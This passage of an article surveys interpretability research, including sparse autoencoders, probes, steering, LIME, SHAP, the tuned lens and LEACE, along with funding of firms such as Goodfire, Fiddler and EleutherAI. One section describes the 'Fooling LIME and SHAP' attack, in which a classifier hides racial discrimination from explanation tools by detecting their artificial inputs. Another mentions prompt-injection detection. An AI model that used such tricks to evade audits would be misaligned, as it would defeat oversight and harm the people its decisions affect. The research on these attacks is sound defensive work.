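# Interpretability startups, nonprofits and their funding

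## What interpretability is and how the work is paid for

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights automatically, so a company can build a language model, sell it to millions of people and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Some interpretability researchers work for the large AI developers, and others work at startups, nonprofits and universities.

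Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse engineer a network's internal parts and how they interact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), led by Lee Sharkey, surveys the branch's unsolved problems. Explainable AI is a separate tradition of methods and software that justify a model's individual decisions, usually by feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), maps of influential inputs and a model's own written reasons can be useful clues but are not mechanistic explanations by themselves. A mechanistic explanation requires researchers to propose what the internal parts do, derive a prediction, and test it by altering the network.

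### One false citation, seen with different tools

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the team asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of its own members, the model apologized and declined to name a paper. Asking the model why it made up an answer in one case and declined in the other would not settle the matter. As Anthropic noted when introducing the research, even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work.

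A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and an activation is the output of a neuron or layer as the model processes an input. If the model gives a false citation, anyone with the model's files can record every activation behind it, but the record is an enormous table of unlabeled numbers.

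The natural plan would be to find out what each neuron responds to and read the table that way. It mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that superposition is part of the reason. A feature, in this field, is a pattern in a model's activations that stands for something, such as a topic or a tone, and superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum:

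h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the list of m activations in a layer, each f is the strength of one feature on the current input, and each w is that feature's direction, also a list of m numbers. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another. If there are more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one feature also includes some signal from others. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

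To see why, suppose two features share a single number, which text about scientific papers pushes up and text about football pushes down. Reading positive values as "papers" and negative values as "football" works unless both topics appear together, when they partly cancel. Shi and colleagues report that a readout of this kind, which cuts off values below zero, recovers almost everything as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features are.

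A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large list. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the tool to AI safety researchers who borrowed the mathematics of compressed sensing and dictionary learning. The recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is to sample a language model's activations, train the autoencoder on them, and then work out what the resulting features mean. If x is the original list of activations, x̂ the autoencoder's copy and a the list of feature strengths, training tries to minimize

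‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in a)

The squared distance penalizes a poor copy, and the count penalizes a copy that needs many features. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and separated the names for which it got at least two facts right from those for which it got every fact wrong. Then they searched for features active almost only on one group. One feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

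Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. They then traced how the features influence each other. A group of connected features, called a circuit, can carry out a small procedure. In Haiku, a set of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress it. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the familiar-name features, enough to prevent a refusal. When the team suppressed those features strongly, the model eventually refused. Apparently a familiar name was enough to produce an answer, whether or not the model had the relevant fact. The team got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, including this one, and its method relies on an imperfect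 replica of the model.

No team can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers use AI models to write and test descriptions of another model's neurons or features, a method called automated interpretability. An AI model might read the passages on which a feature fires, propose the description "names of well-known researchers", and then use it to predict where the feature will fire next. A good score on these predictions is limited evidence of how the network works because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such tests.

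A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The probe multiplies each activation late in the network by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The team had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, check the names and other details in long answers and label each as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. A version that also adjusts the language model reached 0.90, but it caught only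 about 70% of the invented details when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. The team considered this too unreliable for real products.

The Karpathy answer would be a hard case for such a probe, because Obeso and colleagues trained theirs mainly to spot things that do not exist. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, and only the link between them is false. A probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, therefore put a successful probe near the bottom and reserve the upper levels for experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on behavior.

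Researchers usually run such an experiment by steering, which means altering a model's activations as it runs to change its behavior. They multiply a feature's direction d by a strength α and add the result to the activations x, giving x + αd. Ferrando and colleagues did this with 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly every time, and turning up the "known" feature made it supply facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The added vector was large, about twice the size of the activations. Lindsey and colleagues also had to steer strongly in Haiku, and they concluded that their features captured only part of the mechanism.

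Steering doesn't change a model's weights. A developer who wanted to reduce false citations permanently could use the same knowledge of the model's internals to shape what it learns in training. The startup Goodfire calls this intentional design. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents it as an alternative to retraining on different data and hoping that works.

### Who pays, and for what

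Most of the money pays for salaries and computing. Researchers also need access to models, which they cannot always buy. The study on invented names, a small project, lists several sources of support in its acknowledgments. Obeso and Ferrando worked on it in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. Andy Arditi took part in a fellowship program that Anthropic runs. Co-author Neel Nanda directed more money to the project through Manifund, a platform where selected people distribute donors' funds, and the researcher Liv Gorton donated computing. The team did not have to pay for access because it studied models with downloadable weights.

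The funder of a grant of this kind receives no shares and does not get the money back. It expects research, a tool or a trained person in return, and can decline to renew the grant if the results disappoint. Grants suit nonprofits, which have no owners and may not distribute profits, although a nonprofit can also charge for services. Transluce, a laboratory that studies the behavior of AI systems, is a nonprofit.

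A venture-backed company sells shares to investors, who may lose their whole investment but hope to sell the shares later at a higher price, when another company buys the business or when its shares reach a stock exchange. The company therefore needs products, or at least the prospect of them, unlike a grant recipient. The money Goodfire raised from investors in February 2026 was for research, the core product and partnerships, according to Pillsbury (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

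Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose charter names a public purpose. Deng (2024) described it this way in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, when the company announced its first funding, and Salesforce Ventures, a later investor, does too. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the model for many such companies, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. A legal guide from Practical Law notes that the public benefit does not take priority. Directors must report on progress to stockholders at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it. Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in an unlisted company they must together hold at least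 2% of the shares. Directors can therefore put the public purpose ahead of some profit, but outsiders have almost no means of making them do so.

An AI developer pays for its own research team and expects knowledge that it can use on its own models. Lindsey and colleagues describe their aim as understanding models well enough to assess their fitness for purpose. Such a team can examine the internals of models like Haiku, whose weights Anthropic does not release, while outsiders need the developer's permission. In a recent arrangement called embedded assessment, outside researchers examine a developer's models and records from inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations, including Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, and Apollo Research's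 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Apollo, which began in May 2023, evaluates AI systems for deception. According to Apollo Research (2024), it also had an interpretability team in its first year.

Many people divide their time between projects, so workforce counts often use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work that adds up to the same amount.

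### Grants, investment rounds and valuations

In an investment round, a company sells new shares, usually to several investors on the same terms. Early rounds are called seed rounds, and later ones are named by letter (Series A, Series B). A valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares in the company, not the amount of money the company has received.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million Series B round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investors probably bought 12% of the company (150 ÷ 1,250), whereas a grant of the same size would have left the existing owners with all of it. The 12% figure assumes that the valuation includes the new money ("post-money"), as listed on the *Goodfire IPO* page of Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. If the valuation excludes the new money ("pre-money"),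 the investors bought 10.7% (150 ÷ 1,400). Forge estimates valuations from the certificates of incorporation that companies file, and it lists 3,033,335 new Goodfire shares at $49.45 each, which comes to almost exactly $150 million.

Unlike ordinary shares, the new shares also carry a 1x, non-participating liquidation preference, according to Forge. In a sale, these investors can either take back the $150 million before ordinary stockholders receive anything or give up that right and take their percentage of the proceeds. If Goodfire sold for $500 million, their 12% would be worth $60 million, so they would take their money back. At $5 billion, it would be worth $600 million, so they would take the percentage, assuming no later round had reduced it. Investors with this protection can pay more per share than they would for ordinary shares, so multiplying their price by the total number of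 shares can overstate the company's worth. A buyer may still offer far more. In 2026 OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

### Main events

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Alain and Bengio publish work on probes | Obeso and colleagues |
| 2021 | Elhage, Nanda and colleagues publish *A mathematical framework for transformer circuits* | *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* |
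| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in small trained networks | Shi and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Apollo Research begins work | Apollo Research |
| September 2023 | Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to language models | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* |
| August 15, 2024 | Goodfire announces a $7 million seed round | Deng |
| March 27, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues |
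| April 17, 2025 | Goodfire raises a Series A round of about $52 million | Forge |
| February 5, 2026 | Goodfire raises $150 million and publishes its essay on intentional design | Forge; Goodfire |
| November 16, 2026 | OpenAI announces embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | OpenAI |

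## The explainable-AI software industry, 2016 to 2024

Companies were selling explanations of AI decisions years before researchers traced circuits in a commercial language model. A typical model of the period took a table of facts about a person and returned one number, such as the probability that a loan applicant would default. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, change a model's inputs and record how its output changes, which does not require looking inside the model.

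### Demand from regulation

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects a credit application to give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to request them. This "adverse-action notice" is much harder to write when a model weighed hundreds of inputs than when a loan officer worked from a checklist. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Through its explainable AI program, the US defense research agency DARPA funded research on how to explain models' decisions.

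Banks also had to satisfy their supervisors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter about model risk, the danger that decisions based on a model's output will cause losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accepts that bank staff cannot always check a model's theoretical construction, and suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models instead. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance therefore gives banks a reason to buy explanation software but does not require them to.

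### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave like a simple one if you look only at inputs close to the case in question. To explain how a model classified an online post, LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random.
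2. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of a few words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive one means that the word pushed the prediction up. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

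Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the original model's prediction for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. For photographs, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. With 5,000 copies, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. A prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

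Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. A second classifier, trained after the team removed many such words, did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on religious and atheist websites (69.0%, against 57.3% for the first). People with no machine learning expertise could usually tell from the explanations that the second classifier was better, even though it scored lower on newsgroup posts.

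In another experiment the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All its training photos of wolves had snow in the background, and none of the husky photos did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a crude fault, but weaker evidence that they can expose subtle ones, because the team chose a fault that is obvious in a highlighted photo.

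LIME's explanations also depend on its settings and on the random copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the simple model introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP and a worked example

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form: a starting value plus a score for each input. They proved that only one set of scores has three properties they considered desirable:

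- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

These scores are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

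Suppose a lender's model predicts a default risk of 0.20 for an applicant when given no information about them. The prediction is 0.30 given only the applicant's income, 0.35 given only their debt, and 0.60 given both. How much of the 0.40 rise is attributed to income depends on which input is added first, so SHAP averages income's contribution over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
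|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.175 | 0.225 |

On their own, income and debt would raise the risk by 0.10 and 0.15. Their combination adds another 0.15, which SHAP splits equally between them. The final scores are 0.175 for income and 0.225 for debt, a total of 0.40, so the lender could name debt as the larger reason for a rejection. Someone who sees only these scores cannot tell that the combination mattered.

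With M inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. An exact calculation requires a prediction for each of the 2^M sets, which is 4 predictions for two inputs and over a million for twenty. To reduce this number, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. With ten inputs, a set containing only one gets 70 times the weight of a set containing five. LIME would give the one-input set little weight because it barely resembles the original case.

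Most models cannot make a prediction with an input missing. To estimate what a model would predict from income alone, the software can fill in debts from other people's records and average the predictions. This treats income and debt as independent, although they often move together, so some of the filled-in records describe improbable people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof does not specify how to handle unknown inputs, and that the choice affects the result. Two analysts could therefore both compute SHAP correctly for the same applicant and still disagree about the main reason for a rejection.

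### Failures and replies

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can hide racial discrimination from LIME and SHAP by detecting the improbable, artificial records they generate. Its classifier discriminated by race on real records, such as those in COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, but switched to a harmless rule whenever a trained detector recognized an artificial record. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly tested the harmless rule and produced explanations that looked innocent.

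The attack requires control of the model, so it does not show that an honest lender's explanations are wrong. It matters most when an auditor has to rely on explanations of a model that the audited company supplies. The attack also works only if the detector can tell artificial records from real ones, which would be harder if the artificial records were more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment to look for a defense.

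Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether these maps explain what a network has learned. The first compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network with random weights. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both cases. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the team measured the change using the rank correlation of the pixels, a structural similarity score, and the correlation between histograms of the maps' gradients.

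Maps from the Guided Backprop method and its variants hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network. Some other methods did better. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports large changes for plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. But when the researchers multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird in the photo remained visible throughout.

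*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the choice of images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that decided the label, and both passed the modified test. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared also passed the random-weights test. These replies weaken the case against Guided Backprop in particular, but passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the network changes and still explain it poorly. Researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with.

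Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are complete (the scores add up to the prediction) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). If the class of possible models is rich enough, two models can behave in opposite ways near a given case and still receive the same score from such a method.

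For example, if income is a model's only input, its SHAP score is the prediction for this applicant minus the average prediction, such as 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the applicant earned slightly more, the predicted risk could rise in one model and fall in another, even though income scores 0.10 in both. A rejected applicant therefore couldn't learn from the score what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, in the cases the theorem covers, a test that relies only on such scores does no better than random guessing.

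Despite the theorem, an analyst can still change the income, run the model again and look at the answer. Scores are also still useful for some purposes, since LIME helped people notice the header words and the snow. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple models when some inputs are correlated, and shows that scores for groups of inputs can succeed.

### What the companies sold, and what became of them

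Krishna Gade managed engineering at Facebook, where he helped build tools that showed why the News Feed recommended particular posts and ads. He then started Fiddler with Amit Paka; NVIDIA's *AI Explains AI* gives the founding date as 2018. The startup raised $10.2 million in September 2019 "to Make AI Explainable in Every Enterprise", according to a headline on its list of announcements. It raised another $32 million in June 2021. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) describes how the product at that time changed an applicant's salary and other financial details and logged the effect on the predicted risk of default. This is close to the direct test that Bilodeau's theorem does not rule out. The hiring site Hired used Fiddler to explain its assessments of candidates and check them for bias. IBM, Microsoft and Google sold similar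 tools and had more customers.

Fiddler gradually moved away from explanation in its headlines. It promoted "model performance management" in 2022 and 2023, and a "control plane" for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) in January 2026, when it raised another $30 million. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane* (2026) lists monitoring, evaluation, enforceable policies and audit records among the control plane's functions. TechIntelPro puts Fiddler's total funding at $100 million and names healthcare, financial services and insurance as target markets.

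In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million. Fiddler's software still traces how an agent reached a decision. It also tests agents before launch and filters malicious prompts and harmful output, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). The sale was still pending on November 17, when *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (EconoTimes, 2026) appeared.

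TruEra, founded in 2019 by Will Uppington, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta, made a similar change earlier. According to VentureBeat, it began by testing and monitoring conventional models and later added language models. In 2024 the data company Snowflake announced that it would buy TruEra's platform for an undisclosed price and hire all three founders. By then the software checked the inputs, outputs and intermediate results of applications built on language models for problems such as invented facts and toxic text. An intermediate result might be a document retrieved to help answer a question, rather than an activation inside the model.

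Arthur launched in New York in 2019 to detect when deployed models lose accuracy, and later added explanations and bias mitigation, TechCrunch reported. Models often lose accuracy because new data no longer resembles the data they learned from. Arthur raised $42 million in 2022, after an earlier $15 million round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications’ accuracy* (2022). FinSMEs (2022) puts its total funding at more than $60 million. Arthur's chief executive, Adam Wenchel, told TechCrunch that the $42 million round was the largest ever for a startup that monitors machine learning.

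DarwinAI, based in Waterloo, Ontario, sold manufacturers AI for visually inspecting components. Silicon Republic's *Apple has acquired AI start-up DarwinAI and hired some staff* (2024) describes the company's platform as explainable AI. Its customers included Honeywell, Lockheed Martin, BMW, Audi and Intel, and it had raised more than $15 million by 2022. Gurman (2024) reported in *Apple quietly purchased an AI startup this year* that Apple bought the company in early 2024 and that dozens of its employees joined Apple's AI division. He suggested that DarwinAI's techniques for making models smaller and faster could help Apple run AI on its devices, so explainability may have had little to do with the sale.

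### Who paid, and why language models were harder

The buyers were mostly businesses that had to answer for a model's decisions to someone else, such as a regulator, a job candidate or a factory customer. They rarely bought explanations alone. Fiddler, TruEra and Arthur all combined them with monitoring, which is useful every day, whereas a company may need an explanation only after a complaint or during an audit. The largest sale was of Arize, a company known for monitoring and evaluation. The software company Dynatrace agreed to pay $915 million for it (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*) and had completed the purchase by October 2 (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). These prices are weak evidence of the value of explanations, because the acquirers also got monitoring products, engineers and customers.

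US bank guidance did little to create demand for explanations of language models. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the agencies still expect banks to control the risks. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems. Newer companies also sell regulated buyers tools designed for language models.

LIME and SHAP do not fit these models well. Their scores explain a single number, such as a loan model's output, but a chatbot returns text that it could have worded in many ways, so an analyst must first decide whether to explain the exact wording, one claim or the tone. An explanation that uses 5,000 altered copies of a prompt also takes 5,000 runs of a model that needs far more computation than a random forest. The copies are poor substitutes for real text because words depend heavily on one another. A prompt with random words missing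 may be nonsense, or may mean the opposite of the original if the missing word is "not".

The reason for an answer may lie outside the prompt. For Claude's false citation of Karpathy, scores for the words in the question would probably have put "Karpathy" near the top. That ranking would be accurate, but it would not explain why the name led to an answer instead of a refusal.

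## EleutherAI and open tools for interpretability, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, few people outside the large developers could examine a large language model's activations. OpenAI let selected users send text to GPT-3, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the weights.

### From a chat server to a research institute

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. According to EleutherAI, the group finished the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of that year and released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022, was for a time the largest open-source language model. Companies also trained models on the Pile, sometimes without disclosing it. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report that they found the Pile in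 the training data of Jurassic-1, a commercial model, by extracting text through its public interface. The model's developers later confirmed this privately.

Most of EleutherAI's work was unpaid, and the volunteers' full-time jobs had become its biggest obstacle. In early 2023 it incorporated as a nonprofit, with Stella Biderman as executive director. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists its funders as the AI developer Stability AI, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Shivanshu Purohit, the head of engineering, told The NonProfit Times that nonprofit status allowed the group to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. Several of these companies built open models or sold services to people who used them,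 so they probably also had a commercial reason to give. Biderman wrote in the announcement that the group's research had shifted toward interpretability, alignment, ethics and evaluation as access to language models improved.

Researchers can record and alter a model's activations with only its weights, but to find out where a feature came from, they also need the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman pointed out that anyone can search EleutherAI's training data to check whether a model's output is made up or repeated from the data. She also warned that companies increasingly withhold training details even when they release the final weights. She blamed incentives, particularly the legal risk of openness while copyright law on training data is unsettled.

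### Pythia

Pythia is a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI built for research on how models learn. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. Among the other well-known sets of models they compared, the highest number of checkpoints was 30.

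The team trained all the models on data in the same order and released a tool that reconstructs the data used in each step. If a feature appears between steps 65,000 and 66,000, a researcher can read the text used to train the model in that interval. The fixed order also makes comparisons between model sizes fairer, because differences between a large model and a small one can't be due to data order.

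In one Pythia case study, the team went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Because the rest of the setup stayed the same, this is much better evidence that biased text causes biased output than a correlation would be. Another study found that a passage's position in the training data had no effect on whether the model memorized it. In a third, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about frequently mentioned terms after step 65,000, while smaller ones mostly did not. This result is a reason for caution about Pythia itself, because findings from a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

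### The tuned lens

Each layer of a language model adds an update to the list of numbers it receives:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list entering layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is that layer's update. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist suggested applying this conversion to the list at a middle layer and treating the result as the model's provisional prediction. This "logit lens" works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the current input token. One reason for the poor results is that different layers can represent the same information along different directions.

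Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a translation for each layer:

prediction at layer ℓ = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the list b_ℓ initially had no effect. Over 250 training steps, the researchers adjusted them to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, without altering the model. The resulting predictions were more accurate at every depth and less biased toward particular tokens, on models with up to 20 billion weights. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chatbot built from it, so researchers do not always need a new lens for each version of a model. The team also used the changes in prediction from layer to layer to detect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input), often with almost perfect accuracy.

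However, a translation trained to match the final answer may produce that answer at an earlier layer than the model does. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a tuned lens could show "Austin" at a layer where the model is still identifying Texas. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions most important to their lens also tended to matter to the model's output. But according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers who developed a newer method, the Jacobian lens, found that the tuned lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps like identifying Texas.

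In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained matrix with a measured one. They calculate how a small change at layer ℓ would change the final layer and average this over many texts, so they never fit the matrix to the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes two limits. The lens still reads out single tokens, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

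### LEACE

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so researchers sometimes erase the information and see what changes. Older erasure methods also removed much other information. One of them, INLP, removed 360 dimensions of the activations in Google's BERT model to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), but a probe could still partly recover them. *LEACE* (2023), from EleutherAI and three other institutions, describes a method that removed 17 dimensions, after which a linear probe could not recover the parts of speech.

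It rests on a theorem. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at predicting a concept if, and only if, the average activations are the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class average. If two classes have the same average, they get the same average score, and for the usual (convex) ways of measuring error, any variation around that score can only make the classifier worse. The LEACE formula makes the averages equal:

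r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

In this formula μ is the average of the activations, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result erases the concept. No method of this form changes the activations less than LEACE, measured by average squared distance, and LEACE requires no training.

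A nonlinear classifier may still succeed. If an activation is 0 for every verb, −1 for half the nouns and 1 for the other half, its average is 0 for both nouns and verbs, so a linear probe learns nothing. But a rule that checks whether the value is far from 0 separates nouns from verbs perfectly.

The LEACE team tested the method on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their real profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the team trained a new classifier on the erased activations. This may be because LEACE equalizes the average activations for women and men over the whole dataset, but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which still uses LEACE as its main method,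 separates these two conditions.

The team also erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measured how badly they then predicted text:

| Prediction error, in bits per byte | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 4.69 |
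| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random erasures did almost no harm, so the models seem to rely on parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because erasing a concept may also remove other useful features. The team gives this as the reason SAL does far more damage than LEACE when erasing the same concept. LEACE may cause some of this damage too, since it left Pythia 12B performing worse than a program that ignores context.

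### Describing features and training transcoders

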